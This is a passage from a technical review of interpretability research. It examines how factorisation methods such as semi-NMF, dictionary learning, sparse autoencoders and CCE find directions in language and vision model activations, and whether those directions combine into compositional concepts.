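Mutahar and Miller tested whether people can use several atoms to predict a network's decision. They compared ICE's usual explanation, which lists atoms and weights for each class, with a decision tree built from the same kind of atoms. Each branch of the tree depends on how strongly the image matches one atom. Seventy people recruited online, 35 for each format, predicted which of four classes the network would choose for each of six images.

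Participants were right 62.8% of the time with the weights and 74.7% with the tree, compared with 25% for guessing. Those who used the tree were also more confident, and both groups took about the same time. Both formats used ICE's atoms, so the difference probably comes from how the formats presented and combined them.

The tree was easier to use but less faithful. In computational tests with various numbers of atoms and classes, it agreed with the network for 79% of images on average, while the weights agreed for 89%. The trade-off measured here is between human understanding and accuracy in approximating the classifier, not in reconstructing the activations. People also did better with a series of yes-or-no questions than with a weighted sum, which is closer to how factorisation describes activations. This counts against the simplest claim that factorisation is legible.

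Participants in this study and the CRAFT experiments chose an intruder, a group or a class, but were not asked what a combination of atoms represents. They might predict a class correctly by spotting one decisive atom, and a decision tree lets them consider atoms one at a time. To test combinations directly, researchers could show people the crops for two atoms separately and ask which of several new crops uses both. The meta-SAE experiment in the previous section had a similar design but tested a language model instead of people. A stricter test would include wrong answers that contain only one of the two atoms, such as a red square and a blue circle when the correct answer is a red circle.

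## What has factorisation found in language models?

A convolutional network produces one activation vector per position in a photograph, and a language model produces one per token in a text. In a transformer, each token's vector passes through a series of blocks, and every block adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a typical block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. The two obvious things to factorise are the residual stream and the activations of the neurons in the MLP layer.

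### Dictionary learning on BERT

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) factorised the residual stream of BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Earlier work had factorised the fixed word vectors used by older programs, for example splitting "apple" into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile & IT" and 0.42 "other". A fixed vector for "apple" covers both the fruit and the company, but BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so factorising it can show where the network separates the meanings.

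The team used sparse dictionary learning with non-negative coefficients and atoms whose entries could be positive or negative. Because each block only adds to the residual stream, they used one set of atoms for all layers. They also gave frequent words such as "the" less weight so they would not dominate the atoms. To interpret an atom, they read the words and contexts with the highest coefficients for it.

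One atom stands for "left" in the sense of "departed". Its top examples mix several senses of the word in the input layer, but by layer 4 they all have this sense. Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech. A classifier that used only this atom's coefficient in layer 4 could tell the verb "left" from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5% (100% means no errors). A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, but it has to label every word, whereas the researchers had picked this atom because it seemed to specialise in "left".

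Atoms that become active in later layers tend to represent patterns. One responds to unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its top 200 examples in layer 6 were unit conversions, compared with 95.5% in layer 10. Another responds to lists of adjectives. Its coefficient was 9.5 for a sentence that praised an album with a string of adjectives, 8.2 when the adjectives were negative and 6.2 when they were neutral. The label "consecutive adjectives" is therefore incomplete, because the atom's response also depends on whether the adjectives express a judgement.

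The most abstract atoms resemble conjunction atoms. One is active at the beginning of a biography, and masking words in the text shows that the name, birth date, family relations and career all contribute. The layer has evidently gathered this information from several tokens, but the atom doesn't show whether the vector still contains the name and the career as separate directions. Yun and colleagues changed only the input text, so their results show what activates the atoms but not what effect the atoms have in the network.

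### Semi-NMF on MLP neurons

The most detailed study of factorisation in language models is *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025), which factorises neuron activations and tests the resulting atoms by steering. It applies semi-NMF to GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*, and Shafran and colleagues published the revised version at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

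An MLP layer first computes the activations of its neurons. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's output vector, a list of numbers fixed in training, and adds up the results:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₚvₚ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is its output vector. The layer's output is already a sum with one term per neuron, and semi-NMF looks for groups of terms that tend to occur together. Each row of the activation matrix now holds the neurons' activations for one token, and an atom gives every neuron a positive or negative weight.

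This also gives a direct link from an atom to the network's output. An atom with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₚ adds w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₚvₚ to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the table that the model uses to score possible next tokens produces a list of tokens that the atom directly promotes or suppresses. (The list leaves out anything that later layers do with the atom's contribution.)

The program alternates between updating the atoms and the coefficients, as in standard semi-NMF, but it starts from random numbers. Each time it updates the atoms, it keeps the largest 1% of each atom's entries by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so each atom keeps about 143 of them.

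This method limits the number of neurons per atom, whereas SAEs and the BERT study limit the number of atoms per token. The difference matters for conjunction atoms, such as "red circle". In the example with four coloured shapes, sparse coefficients favour the object atoms because each object then needs only one. A limit of one neuron per atom would instead rule out the object atoms and leave the attributes, because "red" has one non-zero entry and "red circle" has two. The 1% limit does not guarantee this for real features, which are spread over many neurons, because a conjunction may not need more neurons than an attribute does. It should at least narrow the range of solutions compared with plain semi-NMF, which has infinitely many exact ones, because mixing two atoms will often produce an atom with too many neurons.

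The activations in the main experiments came from only 200 sentences. The researchers chose 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE atoms, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each.

### Do the atoms detect what their labels describe?

To label an atom, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the texts with the highest coefficients and asked for a description. GPT-4o-mini then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. In Llama, the labels included the word "resonate", "implementing / establishing" and "historical documentation".

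The researchers ran these sentences through the network and calculated the cosine between the atom and each token's activation vector. They kept the highest cosine in each sentence and averaged these values over the five sentences of each kind. The concept detection score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. For example, if the average is 0.3 for sentences about the concept and 0.1 for neutral ones, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1.

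More than 75% of the atoms scored above zero, but an atom with a meaningless label should also do so about half the time. The averages are more informative and vary a lot between layers. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. Shafran and colleagues suspect that the first layer is easiest to split because its vectors have passed through fewer attention layers and so mix fewer concepts. Scores generally rose with the number of atoms, but in layer 12 of Gemma they fell as the number increased from 100 to 400.

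The semi-NMF atoms scored about as well as those of large public SAEs, and sometimes better. A good score means that an atom detects a feature well. But the direction that detects a feature can differ from the one that represents it, as in the "cat" and "happy" example, so a steering test is also needed.

### Steering with one atom at a time

For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues gave the models the opening "I think that" and added one atom while the model continued the text. They used seven strengths, each defined by how far it shifted the model's next-token probabilities. They also subtracted the atom at each strength, since an atom might suppress its concept. Eight continuations per setting gave 112 texts per atom.

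GPT-4o-mini gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, so a text with a concept score of 2 and a fluency score of 0.2 gets only 0.36. For each atom, the researchers kept the best result among the 14 combinations of strength and sign.

They tested 100 semi-NMF atoms per layer against 100 randomly chosen atoms from the public SAEs. They also included difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about a known concept.

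Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested, in both Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though that method starts with a known concept. Shafran and colleagues suggest that subtracting averages also picks up unrelated content from the example sentences, especially in early layers.

The scores are modest. In Llama, semi-NMF averaged 0.10 out of a possible 2 in the first layer, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer. Steering in the first layer expressed the concept fairly well but damaged the model's fluency. In layer 16, the average was higher with the 1% limit (0.31) than with the 10% limit (0.23). Concept detection was less consistent, and the 10% limit did better in layer 12.

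Two features of the design make the absolute scores hard to trust. Keeping only the best of 14 settings inflates every method's score, because the best result is partly luck, and methods with more variable results gain most. Using a single neutral opening also gives little evidence of how an atom behaves in other contexts, such as the middle of a story or a computer program.

The labels are another difficulty, because in later layers each one was based on the tokens that the direction itself promotes or suppresses. A direction that promotes "guitar" and "piano" would get a label about music, so it isn't surprising if adding it produces text about music. Every method had this advantage, so it matters less for the comparison between methods than for the claim that the atoms represent the concepts in their labels.

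GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences and rated the results. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. GPT-4o-mini is therefore reasonably good at telling better texts from worse ones, but 50 examples are too few to rule out a bias towards one method.

In a later steering comparison that included SAEs, *From Directions to Regions* found that prompting the model worked better than any unsupervised method. Controlling a model's output is therefore not enough reason to use these atoms.

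### How fair is the comparison with SAEs?

Besides using a different algorithm from semi-NMF, the public SAEs were trained on different texts, have far more atoms, and reconstruct the output of the MLP layer instead of the activations of its neurons. The last difference may explain part of semi-NMF's lead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task, and found that they were about 100 times smaller with MLP activations than with MLP outputs. The paper attributes this to the nonlinear function that an MLP layer applies to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more natural units than the coordinates of the output.

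Shafran and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same sentences and neurons, with 100 atoms each. Semi-NMF did better than these SAEs in both concept detection and steering, so its lead can't be due only to the choice of texts, the size of the dictionary or the use of activations instead of outputs.

The matched comparison has the opposite weakness, because SAEs normally learn from much more text. SAE training was unstable with only 200 sentences. A weak sparsity constraint left the atoms active on too many tokens, while a strong one produced many "dead" atoms that were never active. The team did tune the SAEs, training 252 with different settings and selecting the best of 2,520 saved versions. But the result mainly shows that semi-NMF is the better choice for a small dataset and a small number of atoms. It doesn't show which method would do better with millions of tokens and tens of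 thousands of atoms.

Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 atoms in these benchmarks and say that larger factorisations would need more engineering. In a survey whose many authors include Shafran and Geva, Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small evaluations and note that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

The comparison in *DUNE* is larger, but its networks process images. *DUNE* lists semi-NMF among the methods that produce more coherent units than the original neurons but do not preserve the network's outputs exactly. It also rates semi-NMF as unstable between runs, whereas the archetypal SAE study found high agreement between them, so stability seems to depend on the setting. For the language models, Shafran and colleagues found that random starting values gave similar scores to starting values from k-means, though this does not show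 that the atoms were the same.

### The neurons for days of the week

Neither evaluation tests whether atoms combine, since each uses one atom at a time. Looking more closely at the atoms for the seven days of the week shows more about how those atoms are built.

Shafran and colleagues marked the neurons with the largest weights in each atom and counted how many each pair of atoms shares. The atoms for the seven days of the week share many neurons with one another and few with randomly chosen atoms. The Saturday and Sunday atoms overlap more with each other than with those for the other five days. Each day's atom also contains neurons that appear in no other day's atom.

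They then increased the activations of these groups in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that", and measured how the logits of the seven day names changed. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7.

| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
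|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Monday's | +2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Only Tuesday's | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Only Wednesday's | −2.7 | −3.2 | +2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Only Thursday's | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Only Friday's | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | +1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Only Saturday's | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
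| Only Sunday's | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.6 |
| Shared by all seven | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.4 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +5.4 | +4.7 |

The shared neurons raise every day by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's own neurons raise that day and lower all the others, except that Thursday's also raise "Wednesday" by 0.6 and Saturday's also raise "Sunday" by 0.7. In both cases, the neurons' own day still rises most. The smallest margin is 1.7, for "Saturday" over "Sunday", which multiplies the odds of "Saturday" relative to "Sunday" by more than five.

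Tuesday's neurons mostly suppress the other days. Amplifying them raises "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowers the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. They are therefore better described as a direction for "Tuesday and not the other days" than as one for Tuesday. Such a direction is useful only when something else has already made a day name likely, which the shared neurons could do. If the effects added, amplifying both groups would raise "Tuesday" by 6.2 and the other days by 1.9 to 3.6.

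The table doesn't establish that the two directions combine, because the researchers amplified each group separately. Nonlinear functions in later layers could make the effect of amplifying both groups together larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The table also covers only day names, so it doesn't show whether the shared neurons raise "January" or "tomorrow" too.

Semi-NMF gave each day a single atom, so it didn't return the shared and separate groups as atoms either. The researchers found the groups by comparing the atoms neuron by neuron, which is possible because each atom uses a limited set of neurons. If every atom had small weights on all the neurons, as a typical PCA direction does, there would be no clear overlap to count.

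### Factorising the atoms again

Recursive factorisation is a more automatic way to find what atoms share. After the first factorisation, Shafran and colleagues treat the atoms as data. They stack them as rows and apply semi-NMF again with fewer atoms:

Wᵀ ≈ U₂W₂ᵀ, and therefore A ≈ UU₂W₂ᵀ

W₂ holds the broader atoms, and U₂ gives how much of each goes into each original atom. Multiplying U by U₂ shows how much of each broader atom goes into a token's activations, so the researchers can label the broader atoms with example texts too. They repeated this to get levels of 400, 200, 100 and 50 atoms, then adjusted all the levels together to reduce the error in rebuilding A. Connecting each broader atom to the narrower atoms it contributes to most produces a tree.

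Researchers tried this on GPT-2 Small with 200 generated sentences about units of time. Atoms for single days merged into atoms for the middle of the week, the end of the week and the weekend, and these merged into one for "day of the week". The weekend atom was active for "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend". On a more general dataset, atoms related to dining merged with each other, and so did atoms related to music. Some atoms with unrelated meanings merged because their words had a similar grammatical role. The researchers picked these trees of merged atoms by hand from a larger number.

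Some merging is inevitable when 50 atoms replace 400, but the atoms that merged were related, even though the program had no access to their labels. Shafran and colleagues see this as the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs, and argue that splitting may reflect how the network itself builds specific features from shared neurons.

They also tested whether broad atoms have the same effects as their narrow ones. They took 50 everyday nouns, looked up their parts and related concepts in a database (a car has tyres, for example) and generated 873 sentences. They factorised the activations into 500 atoms and then 200. For each broad atom with at least two narrow ones, they collected the ten tokens that each narrow atom promoted most and checked how many were among the 50 that the broad atom promoted most.

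On average, the broad atoms covered 46% of these tokens in Llama and 37% in Gemma. With randomly chosen narrow atoms, the figures were 5% and 0%. The narrow atoms under the same broad atom promoted almost entirely different tokens from each other, so the broad atom was not just a copy of several near-identical narrow ones.

The control is too weak to support Shafran and colleagues' claim that this is strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the network's activations and not a product of the method. The method fits each broad atom to help rebuild its narrow atoms, so the broad atom usually points partly in their direction and should promote some of the same tokens, whether or not the network has a hierarchy. A better control would group unrelated narrow atoms, fit a broad atom to each group and measure its coverage in the same way. The weekday experiment is stronger evidence because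 it found separate sets of neurons with visibly different effects, though only for one family of words.

Either way, the structure is a hierarchy, which is little evidence that atoms recombine freely. Names of days in several languages would be a better test. If a layer composes them freely, the French "lundi" should use the same "Monday" atom as the English word, plus a "French" atom that it shares with "mardi". A factorisation fitted without "lundi" should then be able to rebuild the activation vector for "lundi".

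## Do the directions that are found combine as they should?

The steering experiments on language models tested one atom at a time, so they did not show whether adding two atoms gives the right combination. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly for several factorisation methods, using data in which every combination has a label.

### Reference directions from labels

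Stein and colleagues used three small datasets. One contains 1,001 computer-generated images of single objects, each a sphere, cube or cylinder in red, green or blue. Another contains 261 photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes. The last contains 1,125 true or false statements about animals, companies or inventions. The activation vectors for the images came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns each image or caption into a single vector. Those for the statements came from Llama-2 13B Chat, a language model.

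The researchers used the average activation vector of all the red objects as the reference direction for "red". They did the same for the other two colours, the three shapes and the nine colour-shape pairs, which gives 15 directions for the coloured objects.

The test of whether these directions combine uses the cosine between each direction and each image's activation vector, which measures how well the two match. If the "red sphere" direction is a weighted sum of the "red" and "sphere" directions, its match with an image is a weighted sum of their matches. A linear model given only the matches for colours and shapes should then be able to pick out the red spheres. The prediction score measures how well the model does this, averaged over all combinations. It is 1 if the model always ranks the images with the right combination ahead of all the others.

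The reference directions scored 1.000 on the coloured objects, 0.808 on the birds and 0.625 on the statements. (The paper's text gives 0.971 for the coloured objects, but its table gives 1.000.)

Stein and colleagues then looked at the angles between the directions, after subtracting the average of all activation vectors. Directions for different attributes, such as "red" and "sphere", were roughly at right angles, but directions for values of the same attribute, such as "red" and "blue", were not. The directions for the three colours cannot all be at right angles to each other after this subtraction, because they add up to zero if the colours are equally common.

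Neither the prediction score nor the right angles proves that a layer composes its activation vectors. Suppose a layer has a local code, with one neuron for each of the nine coloured objects. The averages for red objects and for spheres both include the "red sphere" neuron, so a red sphere matches both directions and every other object matches at most one. The linear model therefore gets a perfect score, and the colour and shape directions are exactly at right angles. Stein and colleagues' theorem supporting the two properties assumes something close to a local code, because it gives every combination its own random vector. In a layer with a local code, adding a colour direction to a shape direction accounts for only half of the variation among the nine combinations.

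### PCA, clustering and semi-NMF on the same test

The researchers repeated the test with atoms from methods that don't use labels. They also measured how well the atoms rebuild the activation vectors. For a red sphere, the error is the length of what remains after fitting the vector as closely as possible with non-negative amounts of only the "red" and "sphere" atoms, so lower is better. CCE is the researchers' own method.

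| Source of directions | Prediction: objects | Prediction: birds | Prediction: statements | Error: objects | Error: birds | Error: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 |
| k-means | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 |
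| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 |
| Random | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 |

PCA, k-means, dictionary learning and semi-NMF all predict combinations less well than the reference directions. PCA comes close on the coloured objects, although its atoms are poor directions for individual colours and shapes, with an average cosine of only 0.580 with the reference directions. The linear model can add and subtract matches, so it can make up for atoms that mix colour and shape, provided that the atoms together cover the right part of the space.

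Semi-NMF seems to have returned conjunction atoms. For each label, Stein and colleagues scored the best single atom by the probability that a random image with the label matches the atom better than a random image without it. The scores were at least 0.998 for the shapes, 0.94 to 1.00 for the nine combinations of shape and colour, and only 0.79 to 0.84 for the colours. An atom that detected cubes regardless of colour would score about 0.88 for red cubes, so some of the atoms must prefer one colour within a shape. The researchers set CCE to find nine directions. If semi-NMF had as many, it could give every combination its own atom, as in the earlier example with nine coloured shapes.

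On the statements, k-means and dictionary learning had lower errors than the reference directions. This can happen because the error is calculated after fitting new amounts for each activation vector, and the reference directions are averages, which are not designed to minimise this error. The labels are therefore a useful comparison, but not an upper limit on how well a method can do.

### Searching for one attribute at a time

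In compositional concept extraction (CCE), the user chooses how many attributes to look for, how many directions each attribute should have and how many dimensions it may take up.

1. The program starts with a random subspace, a flat slice through activation space with the chosen number of dimensions, and projects all the activation vectors onto it.
2. It clusters the projected vectors with a version of k-means that compares only their directions. The cluster centres are the candidate directions, for example "red", "green" and "blue".
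3. It keeps the clusters fixed and turns the subspace slightly so that they become tighter and further apart. An extra term in the objective keeps each centre close in direction to the average of the same vectors in the full space.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, and stores the directions.
5. It removes from every activation vector the part that lies in this subspace, and starts again to find the next attribute.

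In step 5, CCE places the directions for each new attribute at right angles to all the earlier ones, but step 2 allows any angle between directions within an attribute. PCA requires right angles between all directions, while k-means, NMF and dictionary learning do not require them at all. Unlike ordinary k-means, CCE assigns each activation vector to one cluster per attribute, so a red sphere can be grouped with both the red things and the spheres.

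The example with two colours and two shapes shows why this helps. PCA could not distinguish the colour axis from the diagonal between blue square and red circle. The four objects form two tight clusters on the colour axis, whereas on the diagonal two are at the ends and two are in the middle. CCE would therefore find the colour axis or the shape axis when searching for two clusters in one dimension, but it could return the four objects when searching for four clusters in two dimensions.

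On the images of coloured objects, CCE recovered the reference directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.992. Dictionary learning, the next best method, averaged 0.745. Without the extra term in step 3, CCE's average dropped to 0.78. CCE also had the lowest error of the unsupervised methods on all three datasets, but PCA had better prediction scores on the birds, and k-means had better ones on the statements.

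The researchers made the coloured-objects test somewhat easier for CCE by setting it to find three directions per attribute, which is the true number of colours and of shapes. CCE also depends on balanced data. The more red objects they removed, the less its "red" direction resembled the reference.

Stein and colleagues also applied CCE to larger datasets and named the directions from their best matches. Adding the "white birds" direction to the "birds in hands" direction picked out photographs of white birds in hands. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers chose them and judged them by eye.

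CCE and semi-NMF differed little in accuracy in classification tests based on the directions they extracted. With the largest number of directions, CCE reached 76.5% on bird species and semi-NMF 75.8%, while on newsgroup posts semi-NMF reached 62.2% and CCE 61.7%. CCE was much slower, taking 7,461 seconds on about 10,000 images of skin lesions, compared with 166 for semi-NMF.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations are not sums of their parts, as "hot" and "dog" do not add up to "hot dog". A flat list of concepts also cannot distinguish "(small blue) car" from "small (blue car)". Like other unsupervised methods, CCE does not name the directions it finds, so someone has to inspect examples for each one to name it.

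### Are combinations sums in the first place?

No method can find directions that add up to a layer's activation vectors if those vectors are not close to sums. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, examined this for the vectors that CLIP produces for captions. One dataset pairs 115 adjectives with 245 objects, for a total of 28,175 captions of the form "an image of a [adjective] [object]". For each adjective and each object, they averaged the vectors of all captions that contain it and subtracted the overall average. They call the resulting directions "ideal words". If the captions are compositional, then

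caption vector ≈ overall average + adjective direction + object direction

This uses labels in the same way as the study by Stein and colleagues. Trager and colleagues prove that this choice of one direction per word minimises the total squared error when every combination counts equally.

The table gives their errors as average squared distances. The second dataset pairs 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe. "Real words" means averaging CLIP's vectors for two captions, one with only the adjective and one with only the object.

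| Captions | Sum of ideal words | Real words | Distance between two captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives and objects | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Shoes | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Adjectives and objects, untrained encoder | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Shoes, untrained encoder | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The variance of a set of vectors is half the average squared distance between two of them. By that calculation, the ideal words account for roughly 40% of the variation in the trained encoder. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation gives an error larger than the variance for the last row, which is impossible for the best sum. Still, 40% would mean more here than it does for nine coloured objects, because sums of ideal words could account for only about 1% of the variation if all 28,175 captions had unrelated vectors.

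Some of the structure comes from the wording of the captions, since captions that share a word have similar vectors even before training. Trager and colleagues conclude that untrained encoders are already compositional in this sense. They therefore also looked at "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words. In a three-dimensional projection, the trained encoder's vectors for these words formed a regular shape with roughly parallel edges, but the untrained encoder's did not. Sets of captions that included idioms, such as "cold shoulder", had larger errors than similar sets without them.

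One reason to expect sums in CLIP is that the model's probability for a caption depends exponentially on the dot product of the caption and image vectors, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each caption vector is exactly the sum of an adjective vector and an object vector if and only if adjective and object are independent given the image under the model's probabilities.

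Even imperfect sums can replace the original vectors when classifying images. CLIP named both the adjective and the object correctly for 11.5% of images using 360 ideal words, compared with 7.7% using all 28,175 captions. On the shoes, accuracy dropped from 12.4% with the full captions to 10.8% with ideal words.

Uselis and colleagues extend this work to image vectors and to combinations left out of a probe's training data. Across models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, probes were more accurate on new combinations when a model's vectors were closer to sums. This held whether the probes were fitted on 0.1% or 99.9% of all combinations. The result is better evidence of composition than Stein and colleagues' prediction score, because a local code would fail on new combinations. But it is a correlation across models, and better models might do well on both measures for some other reason.

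Uselis and colleagues also found that the directions for different attributes were nearly at right angles. The average cosine between them was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

### Adding two directions at once

These results describe how activation vectors are arranged but don't show how the network uses them. To test the causal effect of a combination, researchers would have to add two directions to the activations at the same time and compare the result with adding each one alone. None of these studies does this. The experiment with days of the week in GPT-2 Large amplified only one group of neurons at a time.

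Trager and colleagues come closest, with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They replaced the text vectors that control the generator with sums of ideal words. In the ordinary caption "a photo of a green house", the word "house" shifted the meaning of "green" towards a greenhouse. With the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house", the generator drew houses that were green. The sum therefore expressed the literal combination better than the encoder's own vector for the phrase, which evidently differed from the sum.

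The same worked for other colours and objects. The researchers also combined colours from one set of captions with objects from another, although they doubled the object direction to do so. When they added a third direction for the setting, "on the beach" gave good results and "underwater" did not. They show these results as pictures and don't measure how closely the combined effect matches the separate ones.

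A test could measure how each output score changes after adding the "red" direction, the "circle" direction, and both together. If the effects combine, the change from adding both should equal the sum of the separate changes. This will nearly always be true for very small additions, because a network's output is almost linear over short distances. The additions would therefore have to be large enough for the output to reflect both concepts, and the result should also resemble the network's output for a real red circle.

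### Training directions to combine

In *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) train new directions to combine instead of looking for existing ones. Their method, HyperExpress, uses a single image to teach a text-to-image model a new "word" for each object in the image and each of the object's attributes. For a picture of a golden robot, the words stand for "robot", "metal" and "gold", and using them together should make the model draw a similar robot.

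HyperExpress first locates the main objects in an image and finds an ordinary word for each. It then adjusts new words so that the model can redraw the image. During training, an object's new word must stay closer to the ordinary word than the words for its attributes do, and the attribute words must lie within a cone-shaped region that belongs to the object. The method applies these constraints in hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchies because room grows quickly with distance from the centre.

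Finally, HyperExpress finds the directions along which the ordinary words vary most, much as PCA would, and rotates the new words to line up with them. Shi and colleagues take it as proven that ordinary words are composable, so they expect this to make the new words composable too. They cite Stein and colleagues, who tested averages over images and statements rather than word vectors.

This method is very different from plain factorisation because it has no activation matrix and doesn't need a shared set of atoms to account for many inputs. The researchers create the new words as inputs for one image, so the words can show that the model responds sensibly to certain combinations, but not that its layers compose their own activations this way.

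The constraints helped more with separating concepts than with recombining them. Shi and colleagues compared HyperExpress with an earlier single-image method called ICE (unrelated to the NMF method of the same name). Top-1 accuracy in telling the extracted concepts apart rose from 0.325 with ICE to 0.504 with HyperExpress, but the similarity score for images generated from the combined concepts fell from 0.822 to 0.786. They accept some loss of performance in return for combinations that are easier to interpret.

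### Is the problem in the activations or in the method?

When two atoms don't add up to the right combination, the layer may not compose its activation vectors by addition, or the method may have missed directions that do combine. Labels can help distinguish these cases. If the data contain every combination of attribute values equally often, averaging the activations for each labelled value gives the best possible approximation by a sum with one fixed direction per value. If the error is large, the layer does not represent the labelled attributes as a sum, although it might still compose unlabelled ones that way. If the error is small but a method's atoms still fail to combine, the method has missed the directions.

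The results for the coloured objects suggest a problem with the methods, because CCE found directions close to the reference ones without labels, while semi-NMF mixed colour with shape on the same activation vectors. For the true and false statements, even the reference directions predicted their combinations only moderately well, scoring 0.625 compared with 0.461 for random directions. One possible reason is that "true" has a somewhat different direction for statements about animals than for statements about companies, in which case no single "true" atom would suit both. For CLIP's captions, the ideal words already give the best sums available, so any method that uses one fixed direction per word would leave an average squared error of at least 0.23 for the adjectives and objects, and at least 0.16 for the shoes.

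## Which kinds of composition can a sum of directions not express?

Even the best sums left part of CLIP's caption vectors unexplained. A plain sum also doesn't express which attribute belongs to which object, so the compositional code could not distinguish a red circle beside a blue square from a blue circle beside a red square. Neuroscientists call keeping such pairs together the binding problem. It arises when one activation vector has to represent both objects, as CLIP's single vector for a whole image does. A convolutional layer avoids it when each object is at a different grid position.

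### How a network could keep pairs together

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) survey mechanisms that would preserve such relations and consider how these mechanisms would appear in a search for features. They describe their arguments as conjectural, and most of the arguments concern idealised networks.

One option is to give each object its own slot. The network multiplies the vector for the left object, x, and the vector for the right object, y, by different matrices before adding them:

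activation vector = M₁x + M₂y

"Red on the left" and "red on the right" are now different directions, so the two scenes have different vectors. Attention layers do something similar, because they transform information from other tokens before adding it to the residual stream. The result is still a sum, and sparse dictionary learning could decompose it. But it would probably return a separate atom for each feature in each slot, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features. With two slots, 1,000 features become 2,000 atoms, and nothing in the dictionary connects the two atoms for "red". Researchers could look for the connection by checking whether a single matrix maps many of one slot's atoms onto the matching atoms for the other slot.

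Echo features could also cause steering to target the wrong direction. Suppose each token's vector contains its own content plus a transformed copy of the previous token's content. A probe for toxic text, fitted only on harmless words that follow toxic ones, would learn the direction for "the previous token was toxic". Subtracting that direction might do little if later layers mainly use the direction for "this token is toxic".

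Another option is to multiply the vectors instead of adding them. The outer product of a colour vector and a shape vector is a table of products, with one entry for each pair of their numbers. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), circle is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), the table for a red circle has a 1 in the "red, circle" entry and zeros elsewhere. Adding the tables for a red circle and a blue square gives a different result from adding those for a blue circle and a red square, because the two scenes fill different entries. In this simple case, the outer product is the local code from Thorpe's examples, with one neuron per combination.

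The outer product, or tensor product, of two vectors of 512 numbers is a table of 262,144 numbers, so most proposals compress it back to the original size. A factorisation would tend to return one atom per pair of features, up to a million for 1,000 features, and would miss pairs that are rare in the data. These conjunction atoms would be faithful to the layer, because it would represent each pair as a unit. The evidence that networks do this is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP and some signs of such structure in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

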